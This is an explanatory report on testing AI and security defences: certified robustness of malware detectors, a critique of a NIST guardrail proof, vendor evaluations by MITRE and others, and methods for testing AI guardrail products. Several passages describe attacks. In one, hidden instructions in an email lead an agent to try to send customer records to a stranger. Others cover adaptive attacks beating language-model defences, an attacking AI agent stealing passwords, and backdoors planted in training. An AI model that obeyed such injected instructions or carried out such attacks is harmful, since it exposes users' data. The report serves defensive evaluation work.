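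The distance in the formula doesn't suit files, because it compares two inputs position by position. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so the two versions differ at nearly every position.

Network traffic has a similar problem. An intruder who steals a database in ten minutes could instead spread the theft over a night. The connection's duration and packet rate would change greatly, but the intruder would still have the database. A radius of 1.16 around the first connection might cover a difference of a second or an hour, depending on how the engineers scaled the numbers, and it would probably exclude most other ways to carry out the same theft.

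Some researchers still calculate certificates from numerical summaries of this kind. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each Windows program by 2,381 features, such as details of its header and the libraries it uses. They sort the features into groups of about 50, blank out a random fifth of the groups, add noise to some of the rest and take a majority vote over 50 such copies. The resulting radius applies to the features, and a tool that automatically rewrites a program may change many of them at once, so a buyer can't tell from the radius alone which rewritten programs it covers. Their detector did better than an unprotected one against such a tool, but that result comes from ordinary testing, not from the certificate.

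### Certificates counted in bytes

A more useful certificate for malware would hold against any attack that edits no more than a set number of bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides one that covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, and applies it to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes.

One method makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each at random, runs the detector on every copy, and takes the majority result. Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion and an attacker has replaced 128 bytes. The chance that a copy loses all 128 is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. The detector responds to those copies as it would to copies of the original file. If it classified nearly all copies of the original as malicious, it must therefore classify more than half the copies of the altered file as malicious.

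At 139 bytes the chance falls below half and the guarantee disappears. With an ordinary majority vote, no file can have a certified radius above 138 bytes at this setting, even if the detector classifies it with complete confidence. Deleting more bytes raises this limit but leaves the detector less of the file to analyze. The table shows the results on two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 from public sources and VTFeed from the scanning service VirusTotal.

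| Collection | Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
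| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.01% |

At its best setting on Sleipnir2, the detector classified 91% of the files correctly and certified those results against 128 edited bytes. Checking every possible edit of that size would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the model, but the voting method needs only thousands. Huang and colleagues also moved the decision threshold to favour the malware label, since attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. This raised the median certified radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

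The VTFeed results are much worse. A guarantee of only 68 bytes lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. An operator would need to know how much of that drop came from false alarms, since most files on a normal computer are harmless.

A limit of 128 bytes is small, but edits within it can still defeat some security checks. Many security teams scan files with YARA, a tool that looks for patterns written by analysts. In a sample of files, Huang and colleagues found that 83% of YARA matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could probably avoid most of them with an edit that small. RS-Del can sometimes guarantee that an edit of this size won't change its result.

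But real attacks don't have to stay within the limit. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no cap on the number of edits, and four of them changed files far more than the certificates covered. They had to run these attacks to learn that RS-Del still resisted four of the six better than the unprotected detector did, and that it cut the success rate of one attack, which previously had no known defence, by 20 percentage points.

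### Guarantees about kinds of change

Other guarantees limit the type of change an attacker can make instead of its size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, a 2024 paper, presents a guarantee against attackers who overwrite a patch of a file or insert new content, and applies it to three neural detectors. Huang and colleagues object to a similar design, arguing that many published attacks aren't limited to a patch.

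Gimenez and colleagues drop the size limit. They list the transformations available to the attacker, then choose features that those transformations can increase but never decrease, such as the number of sections in a program. They also build the detector so that its score never falls when a feature rises. The attacker can then apply the listed transformations any number of times without making the program look less suspicious.

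This fits malware much better than a radius. The drawback is that the detector has to ignore any sign that a file is harmless if an attacker could add it, including some that ordinary detectors use. The proof also depends on the list being complete. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features on the assumption that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, and an attacker who has it can reduce some of them. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if someone keeps the list up to date as attackers gain new abilities. Someone has to study what attackers actually do to find out whether the list is complete.

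### A certificate can protect a wrong answer

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security" that certificates may give users more confidence than they should have. Their main objection, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest one that would get a different answer, but doesn't establish that the present answer is right. If an attacker has already disguised a malicious file well enough, a smoothed detector could call it harmless and certify that answer.

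A classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75% of the time can still get a certificate for every input. With two possible answers and a noise level of σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.34. A malware detector built this way could certify every piece of malware as harmless.

A certificate also covers only one way of measuring change. For example, a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high might have a certified radius of 1.16. If an attacker alters every colour value by one level out of 255, nobody will see the difference, but the total change is about 1.52, which is outside that radius. The attack may still fail, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

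Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, because attackers who know the radius can skip searching within it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also fear "security theater", in which an organisation hears the word "guarantee" and neglects its other protections. This is plausible, but they give no examples of it happening with certified models.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already defended certificates against similar doubts in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp stands for a family of distances that includes the one above.) They argue that certification is a way out of the cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them. They also consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical role. That is a good reason to reject a model that fails, but meeting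 a minimum requirement is not enough to justify trust, especially if attackers can make large changes.

Cullen and colleagues also partly answer the objection about wrong answers when they explain how to evaluate certificates. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a model is both right and certified. The classifier that ignores its input would do badly on this measure, because the testers know the correct answers. Cullen and colleagues accept that the problem arises in live use, when nobody knows whether a file is malicious. So certified accuracy can be a sound test result even though a certificate on an individual file is a poor reason to trust it.

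The two sides also disagree about whether certified robustness reduces accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argue that the two need not conflict in theory if the classes are well separated. Malware may not meet that condition, because its developers try to make it resemble harmless software, and RS-Del lost accuracy on both collections of files. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted certified defences.

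Certificates have one clear advantage for an evaluation protocol. Two laboratories that certify the same model on the same files, with the same settings, should get nearly identical results, which is not true of two teams inventing attacks. But there is not yet a common basis for comparing certification methods. Cullen and colleagues point to VNN-COMP, an international competition that compares one family of these methods using shared code and fixed computing environments, but it doesn't include randomised smoothing.

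### What the NIST proof establishes

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior NIST scientist and first author of the agency's taxonomy of attacks, published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), which followed Vassilev's 2025 preprint of the same title.

The preprint makes three main assumptions:

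- An organisation has a policy that determines which prompts are unacceptable.
- Prompts can be of any length, and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
- A guardrail is a "checker", which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and there is a proof of it that the checker can verify.

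The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement about an unacceptable prompt that the checker can never verify. Vassilev adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is itself a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
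3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first verified case and outputs that prompt.
4. This program would be short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
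5. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that only longer programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

The theorem doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything can't verify the statement either, but no attack will get past it. The same is true of a more useful system that accepts only fifty approved questions.

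The proof also takes its prompts from a set that Vassilev defines as the prompts the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The search program in step 3 must be able to list the members of that set up to any given length, and a program that could do that could also serve as the filter.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail, although nobody could write it. He also correctly points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt within the limit. This point doesn't require Gödel's theorem, but it is a good reason not to believe a vendor who claims to have tested everything.

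The theorem rules out a checker that can prove every truth about unacceptable prompts. It places no limit on how rare or expensive successful attacks could become, and Vassilev notes that it doesn't show attackers how to find them. It is also compatible with randomised smoothing, whose claims cover only inputs close to a particular one. The theorem doesn't measure how many harmless questions a guardrail would have to refuse in order to stop attacks.

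### Does the proof support continuous monitoring?

NIST concludes that organisations should give up "one and done" security. It recommends that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, keep searching for new attack prompts, and that organisations update their guardrails against whatever the teams find. It also recommends preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

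This is good advice, but the best evidence for it comes from experience. Adaptive attackers beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, and malware families changed from month to month in Li and colleagues' data. These findings give organisations good reason to monitor and update their defences, even without Vassilev's proof.

The theorem alone doesn't show that updating a guardrail helps, because it applies equally to the updated one. Vassilev makes a separate, more practical argument for updates. Prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones, so attackers have to keep finding new weaknesses, which may eventually take more resources than they have.

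That could happen if defenders can find and fix weaknesses with less effort than attackers need to find new ones. An organisation could check by recording how many tries, or how many hours of expert work, its red team needs to break the system after each update. If the effort doesn't rise, the updates are only blocking individual prompts, and the organisation would do better to restrict what the AI system can do when a guardrail fails.

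## Who tests security products today, and why do buyers still lack an agreed result?

A few independent organisations attack commercial security products in a laboratory and publish the results. Buyers still lack an agreed result because these organisations choose different attacks, count successes in different ways and mostly test only products whose vendors agree to take part.

Most of the tests cover endpoint products, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an intrusion and can block programs or isolate machines. These products rely heavily on machine learning but also use hand-written rules and lists of known threats, and the testers score all of these together. This suits buyers, because they are buying the whole product, but a good score is only weak evidence of how well the machine-learning part would cope with someone trying to fool it.

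### How MITRE's evaluations work

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs security programmes, some of them for the US government. In 2015 it introduced ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, and in 2019 it began evaluating products against them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), a team of 12 to 15 people picks real criminal or state-backed groups each year, reproduces their methods with MITRE's own attack software and records how each product responds. The 2024 imitation of the LockBit ransomware gang used 31 techniques.

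MITRE's 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that often tricks help desks into handing over access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* (2025) explains that MITRE ran two detection tests, which recorded what the products noticed, and seven protection tests, which recorded whether they stopped an attack and how much the attacker had achieved by then. One protection test contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another because malicious changes to a login system were too hard to tell from ordinary administration. Any test of this kind can have the same problem, because testers can't score a product without knowing which activity is malicious.

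MITRE doesn't rank vendors or set a pass mark. It wants organisations to decide for themselves which product fits their needs, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports. The differences in alert counts are a good argument for this. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. The products with fewer alerts hadn't necessarily missed anything, because they group related alerts into one case. How much that matters depends on how many analysts a buyer employs. But Forrester finds that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, so vendors often do it for them.

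The imitated attackers in MITRE's test follow a plan modelled on a known group and don't redesign it for each product. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls this a kind of open-book test, because MITRE announces the threat beforehand and vendors can adjust their products as the test proceeds. When Nasr and colleagues retested language-model defences, by contrast, the attacker could adapt to the defence.

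### How several vendors can all claim 100%

In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed to be the only vendor with a perfect score in MITRE's test, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. Techzine traces the conflicting claims to what each vendor counted. A product can respond to a step in an attack by raising an alert that identifies the attacker's technique, or by only logging the step. Palo Alto Networks counted the alerts, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted any detection.

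Suppose an attack has 100 steps. Product A raises an informative alert for all of them. Product B records all 100 but raises alerts for only 85. Both vendors can truthfully claim 100%, but an analyst using Product B would have to search the logs for the other 15 steps, and might have no reason to look.

Vendors can also get a high score by changing the product's settings. In 2024 MITRE mixed much more harmless activity into the test to make it realistic. Techzine reports that some vendors then set their products to raise alerts for all kinds of activity, which would have been unworkable for a real security team. After that round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned buyers not to trust claims of 100%. SecurityWeek quotes her as saying that vendors who make such claims have probably shown only part of their results, used unrealistic settings or treated the evaluation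 as a competition.

Despite the warning, several vendors advertised detection or protection rates of 100% in particular categories after the 2025 round. Average detection was close to 100% that year, compared with 73% in 2023, and Techzine takes this as a sign that the test is out of date. Another explanation is that vendors who expected to do badly stayed away. Two thirds of the participants in 2024 had detected less than half of the attack steps, and many of them didn't return.

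### Why Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left

The enterprise test had 30 participants in 2023 (29 according to Techzine), 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). The loss of Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks in 2025 mattered most because all three are major vendors that had taken part for years.

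Microsoft withdrew from the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in June 2025. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, praised MITRE and said the decision would free resources for product innovation and for the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme to improve its own security. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons in September. SentinelOne wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks wanted to speed up work on its platform.

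Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that the test takes a lot of vendors' time, but gave Infosecurity Magazine two further explanations. He said that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and may have gone too far, and that it had stopped holding the annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at ManageEngine, another vendor, added that MITRE had started counting alerts in 2024, which vendors find hard to tune for, and had added cloud systems in 2025. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity and gain little security, although CrowdStrike took part that year.

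The vendors' explanation is probably true but incomplete. Palo Alto Networks had its product in another demanding test in the summer of 2025, run by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, and has since joined another in Britain. It evidently had some time for independent testing, so it must have thought MITRE's test was a worse use of it. A vendor that has already advertised a perfect score also has little commercial reason to repeat the test, and risks a lot if the next one is harder. However, none of the three companies has given this as a reason.

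Clancy promised to bring back the vendor forum for 2026. In February 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council to support ATT&CK in the long term. When the British test was announced in September, Clancy told Poireault that MITRE welcomed vendors' "continued investment in independent security testing".

### A pass mark for endpoint products

Unlike MITRE, AV-Comparatives certifies products that do well enough. Its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed its 2026 enterprise test. According to DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), a short AI-written summary, the test used 50 attack scenarios, some built with the help of AI, and the pass mark was 92%.

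AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) describes the previous year's round, which had the same pass mark. Testers ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products. Each attack had up to three phases: getting a foothold on one machine, spreading through the network, and stealing or damaging data. If the product didn't block the attack in one phase, the testers went on to the next.

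The score depends on how early the product responds. AV-Comparatives takes the share of attacks that the product had blocked by the end of each phase and averages the three figures. It does the same for the share that the product had reported, then averages the two results. One of the products that failed, "Vendor A", scored as follows:

| | By end of phase 1 | By end of phase 2 | By end of phase 3 | Average |
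|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 74% | 94% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Attacks reported | 76% | 94% | 100% | 90.0% |

Vendor A's combined score was 89.7%, below 92%, but it eventually blocked every attack, as did the other 11 products. Penalising late responses is reasonable, because an intruder who reaches the third phase may already have administrators' passwords. Still, even the two vendors that failed could have truthfully advertised that they prevented 100% of attacks. Bitdefender (2026) advertised "100% Prevention" after the 2026 test. In 2025 its product had earned that description in the strongest sense, by blocking all 50 attacks in the first phase, but a buyer can't tell from the slogan whether a product blocked every attack that early or only eventually.

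The other product that failed, "Vendor B", scored 91.7%. It would have reached 92% if it had blocked and reported one more attack in the first phase. It might have failed even then, because certification also depends on an estimate of what each product would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years. The estimate includes the purchase price, the damage from late responses and the work caused by false alarms. Vendor B raised false alarms in four or five harmless scenarios, which added about $2,640 per computer to the estimated cost of a product with a list price of $195.

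This penalty matters because vendors choose their own settings and could otherwise block nearly everything. CrowdStrike set everything to the maximum, a level called "Extra Aggressive", and ESET set its product to hold suspicious files for up to five minutes while it analysed them. AV-Comparatives publishes the settings, so buyers can at least copy the configuration that produced the score.

AV-Comparatives' false-alarm test is too coarse to measure the rates that matter in daily use. It grades products by how many harmless scenarios they disturb, from none to more than five. Telling a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000 would require hundreds of thousands of harmless events. Results also differ between laboratories. ESET raised false alerts in two or three of AV-Comparatives' harmless scenarios, but it was not among the vendors whose products blocked harmless activity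 in MITRE's 2025 test. AV-Comparatives counted alerts as well as blocks, while MITRE mainly looked for blocks.

AV-Comparatives does not tell vendors in advance when the test will start or what the attacks will be, so tuning a product for it is harder than for MITRE's test. But once a product blocks an attack, the testers end that scenario, whereas an adaptive attacker would try again with a version designed to avoid whatever the product detected. The sample is also small, so a product that blocks all 50 attacks could still miss about 6% of similar ones.

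Vendors that fail may remain anonymous. AV-Comparatives has different rules for its other tests of business products. In July 2026 it approved 15 of 16 products in a separate test. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) gives that test's pass mark as 90% in each of two protection tests, and also sets out limits on false alarms. For a detection test in May, AV-Comparatives (2026) publicly listed only the products that passed. A buyer who can't find a product on such a list doesn't know whether it failed or never entered.

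### What PIVOT does differently

SE Labs, a British testing company, announced a programme called PIVOT on 15 September 2026. Its testers had been attacking products since July, imitating known hacking groups from the first break-in to the theft of data. Poireault names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. SE Labs plans to publish results in January 2027.

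Vendors have much less opportunity to prepare for SE Labs' test than for MITRE's. SE Labs doesn't reveal which groups it is imitating until testing has finished, according to its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. Vendors also can't retune their products during the test, except through updates that all their customers receive. *Inside the PIVOT Pilot* describes this rule for a trial run and promises the same methods for the public test. Every product faces the same scenarios, which makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the testers apparently don't build attacks around one product's weaknesses. SE Labs presents the results as a comparison between products and has not mentioned a pass mark.

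SE Labs will let analysts from Gartner and Forrester, two firms that advise companies on technology purchases, examine its evidence before publication. This is a sensible compromise for a laboratory that wants to keep its attacks secret without asking buyers to take its word for the result.

The pilot's results stayed private. SE Labs says Cisco and Trend Micro took part, but neither is among the five vendors named in September. That list may be incomplete, and both companies could have had other reasons to stay out. Still, if vendors can see a private result before deciding whether to enter the public test, the published results will tend to come from products that did well.

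### Who pays, and whether vendors can refuse

The US Department of Defense backs MITRE's evaluations. AV-Comparatives receives subsidies from public bodies, including the European Union and the Austrian region of Tyrol. Vendors can enter its public tests for free, according to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, but may have to pay to use its logo or get detailed feedback. SE Labs publishes reports and also sells private tests.

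NSS Labs, an American laboratory, has a stricter policy. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it pays for its group tests itself and wouldn't accept money from vendors for them. It recovers the cost by selling research subscriptions to buyers and, once the results are out, selling marketing rights to vendors.

All these commercial arrangements give laboratories some reason to keep vendors satisfied, since a company whose product did badly will not pay to advertise the result. That doesn't show that any laboratory has adjusted a result. NSS Labs suggests checking whether any product failed. By that standard AV-Comparatives' enterprise test does well, with three failures among 14 products. But the check doesn't account for products that stayed out of the test. NSS Labs believes that a product "good enough to sell is good enough to test", so it doesn't let vendors opt out.

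This policy had already led to a lawsuit. CrowdStrike had hired NSS Labs to test its product privately, disliked the quality of the work and refused to take part in a public test. NSS Labs got access to the product through another company and tested it anyway. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to block publication. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published a poor rating. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs conceded that the results were inaccurate. Its testing had been incomplete, and it had not properly turned on the product's prevention features.

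A second case concerned the rules of testing. In 2018 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include vendors and laboratories, adopted a standard for how laboratories should conduct tests and deal with the vendors they test. NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET that September, alleging that vendors had agreed to boycott any laboratory that did not follow the standard. AMTSO denied the allegation, and the case ended without a trial. NSS Labs closed in 2020 but later resumed testing.

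A laboratory that needs vendors' permission can publish only the results they are willing to risk. But a laboratory working without the vendor's help may configure the product wrongly and publish a result that is unfair to the vendor and useless to buyers.

### New methods for products that protect AI

In 2026 three organisations set out methods for testing products that protect chatbots and AI agents. NSS Labs released its method in April (NSS Labs, 2026). SecureIQLab, another testing company, started a test the same month and said that it would consider up to 20 vendors and that none of them had commissioned the work (SecureIQLab, 2026). AMTSO instead wrote guidance for other laboratories and adopted it on 2 September (AMTSO, *Documents*). A June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (AMTSO, 2026), describes the approach in detail.

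| Method | Attacks | Do attackers adapt to the product? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO (June draft) | Each laboratory chooses its own | Not a requirement | None |
| SecureIQLab | 32 scenarios, covering a model's inputs, its outputs and the documents it retrieves | Apparently not, as the scenarios are set | Unclear |
| NSS Labs | Hundreds of thousands of variations, matched to the product's documented features | Apparently not, though vendors can't see all the test cases beforehand | Apparently none; NSS Labs does not aim to name a winner |

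AMTSO's draft would prevent some serious mistakes. Under its rules, an attack normally counts only if it works with the security product switched off. This would have excluded the fixed attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on GPT-5 Mini, which failed even without a defence. The draft also recommends checking the attacks again after the test, since the maker of the underlying model may have updated it in the meantime.

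Under a related rule, if the language model refuses a harmful instruction by itself, the tester records a refusal and gives the security product no credit. The product gets credit for stopping the harm at any stage. For example, if hidden instructions in an email cause an agent to try to send customer records to a stranger, the product can miss the email and still succeed by blocking the transfer. If it raises an alert only after the records have been sent, the tester counts that as detection but not prevention.

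AMTSO also wants laboratories to repeat runs when a model's behaviour varies and to report the spread of outcomes. It wants them to report false positives separately, using tests that include legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data. A regulator could reasonably adopt many of these rules. But they leave each laboratory to choose the scenarios, the number of repetitions and the definition of a severe attack, so two laboratories could follow the guidance carefully and still disagree about which product is better.

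SecureIQLab's choice of scenarios is more specific, with all 32 linked to two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, the OWASP LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS. SecureIQLab also follows AMTSO's rules on notice. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) shows that SecureIQLab publicly posted its test plan and notified vendors on 23 March, 12 days before testing began, and gives 20 July as the publication date. Such an entry helps buyers see that a laboratory announced its plan and didn't choose the method after seeing the results, but it doesn't mean AMTSO considers the 32 scenarios sufficient.

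NSS Labs covers eight areas, including resistance to injected instructions, data theft, the use of tools by agents, and speed. It tests each product only on the features its vendor publicly documents, because it doesn't expect any product to have them all. AMTSO's draft has a similar principle. This approach is fair to vendors of specialised tools, but it makes results hard to compare. Suppose one vendor says its guardrail screens text and images, and another claims only text. If the first product does badly on images, its report will show a weakness. The second will have no image result, although its customers may be just as exposed. NSS Labs says buyers should combine products that cover each other's gaps, and reports by feature are useful for that purpose.

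The large number of attacks is only limited evidence of robustness, because hundreds of thousands of variations can all fail for the same reason if the product recognises what they have in common. The search attack that beat most of the retested language-model defences made far fewer tries, but used the result of each one to guide the next. NSS Labs does hide part of its test from vendors, which helps because they can't train their products on cases they haven't seen.

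Vendors also help develop these methods. Four of the 14 contributors to AMTSO's draft work for Gen Digital, the company behind Norton, or its subsidiary Avira. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an earlier NSS Labs white paper on testing guardrails, according to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026). All three companies sell guardrails. Excluding vendors would be foolish because their engineers know how these products fail, but buyers should know who helped write the methods.

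The three methods test products that protect other companies' AI agents. They aren't meant for agents that do security work, such as triaging alerts, so a buyer can't use them to find out whether a triage agent will wrongly close a real alert.

In July 2026 CREST, an industry body that assesses security service providers, added an optional AI module to its accreditation for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, explains that providers who use AI in their work can have an independent assessor check that they govern it responsibly. CREST can enforce the requirements through its existing complaints and disciplinary process. The accreditation applies to the service provider and doesn't cover the robustness of any security product, even one the provider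 has tested.

### Why agreement is hard

One obstacle is cost. AV-Comparatives describes its enterprise test as largely manual and expensive, even though its testers can prepare 50 scenarios once and run them against every product. A test with adaptive attackers needs new work for each product. If three people each spent ten working days on each of 14 products, the test would take 420 days of work, nearly two years for one person, and they would have to repeat it the following year. AI agents can already do part of this work and should make it cheaper, but laboratories would then have to show that different products had faced equally capable attackers.

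Someone also has to pay for that work, and vendors have little reason to. A harder test is likely to lower their scores, while competitors who choose an easier test can keep advertising 100%. MITRE's experience suggests that even a well-known test can't get much harder unless its participants agree. Buyers could change this by refusing to consider products without a result from a particular test. For now they accept results from many tests, so a vendor that dislikes one can enter another.

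Laboratories must also decide whether to keep their attacks secret. If they announce the attacks, as MITRE does, anyone can see what the test involved, but vendors can tune their products for it. If they keep the attacks secret, vendors have to prepare for attacks in general, but outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether it was fair. Publishing the attacks afterwards helps, but the laboratory then needs new ones for the next round, so scores from different years are no longer comparable. Clancy warns against comparing MITRE's results across years for this reason. Laboratories can never publish some attacks, because doing so would help criminals or breach a licence. AV-Comparatives, for example, uses some commercial attack software under terms that stop it from giving vendors the resulting samples.

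Even a perfect test's results would soon be outdated. When SE Labs publishes its first PIVOT results in January 2027, some of the testing will be about six months old. Vendors of endpoint products update them far more often than that, and an update can change a product's behaviour everywhere within hours. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in one day. A product that protects an AI agent can also become weaker even if it hasn't changed, when the developer of the agent's model releases a new version. Cisco's security research group, Talos, has therefore proposed replacing occasional tests with continuous assurance, but continuous testing would cost more and require even more cooperation from vendors.

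## How do operators decide how far to trust an automated defence?

Most operators watch how a tool performs on their own network, let it investigate and recommend actions, and require a person's approval before it does anything disruptive. This protects them fairly well from mistakes they can see. But they learn little about how the tool would cope with an adaptive attacker, and there is no accepted test for this.

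### Trust and reliance

Trust in a tool is an attitude, and it doesn't always match the decision to rely on it. An analyst may trust a triage agent but still check all its work because company policy requires it. Another may distrust the agent but accept its verdicts because 300 alerts are waiting.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the tool does a particular task. People who over-trust a tool accept wrong verdicts, and people who under-trust it redo correct work or delay an urgent response. The same analyst can make both mistakes with one tool, for example by rechecking routine phishing reports that it handles well but accepting its verdict on an unfamiliar attack. A tool can display a confidence score to help analysts decide when to trust it, but *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts'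 decisions when some errors are far more serious than others.

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argue in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019) that defenders should rely on AI but not trust it. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating a task while keeping some control, including the power to stop it.

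They argue that delegating without control is justified only if you can predict from a system's past behaviour that it will do what you expect, and you know how much you would lose if it didn't. They say that an AI defence's past behaviour can't support that prediction. It doesn't show how the system will handle future attacks, and it can't rule out tampering, because a hidden flaw planted during training can stay inactive until an attacker triggers it. Testing can't settle the matter either, because nobody can try every possible input.

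Taddeo and colleagues still want organisations to delegate work to AI, under three conditions. Suppliers should develop models and manage their data in house, train the models against other AI systems that attack them, and monitor them constantly. To monitor a system, the supplier keeps a clone of it in controlled conditions and raises an alert when the live system behaves differently from the clone. They accept that this may cost too much for ordinary commercial products, but want it in full for national security and defence.

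The central point is sound, because most of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had excellent records until someone designed an attack for them. But a good record is still a reasonable guide to how a tool handles attacks that criminals reuse. The clone could reveal that someone had tampered with the live system, but it wouldn't help much against evasion, because an identical model would make the same mistake.

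### When there is no time to ask a person

Some attacks move faster than anyone can approve a response. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation. CrowdStrike found that an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, the agent had stolen five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins.

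An analyst on duty can often respond within 29 minutes, but not within 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it benefits from stressing the fastest cases. Rapid7, another security company, found that people still carry out most of the attacks it tracks. Even so, an operator that requires human approval for every isolation will sometimes act too late.

The argument for control still holds, because operators can control a tool in other ways. An operator can decide in advance that the tool may isolate laptops but never the servers that run a hospital's equipment, and that it must stop after twenty isolations in an hour. Staff can then review what it did and reconnect any healthy machines. However, reviewing the tool's actions won't reveal the attacks it missed. To find those, someone has to recheck a sample of the alerts it closed and regularly stage attacks to see whether it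 detects them.

### What fewer than one in ten actually said

In June 2026, news sites reported a collapse of trust in AI tools that test systems for weaknesses. The figure in Fadilpašić's (2026) *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* comes from Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), but Cobalt didn't describe it as a measure of trust. Cobalt's summary says that full automation "as a preferred approach" fell by 20 percentage points in a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* instead reported a fall in the share of organisations "relying entirely on AI automation".

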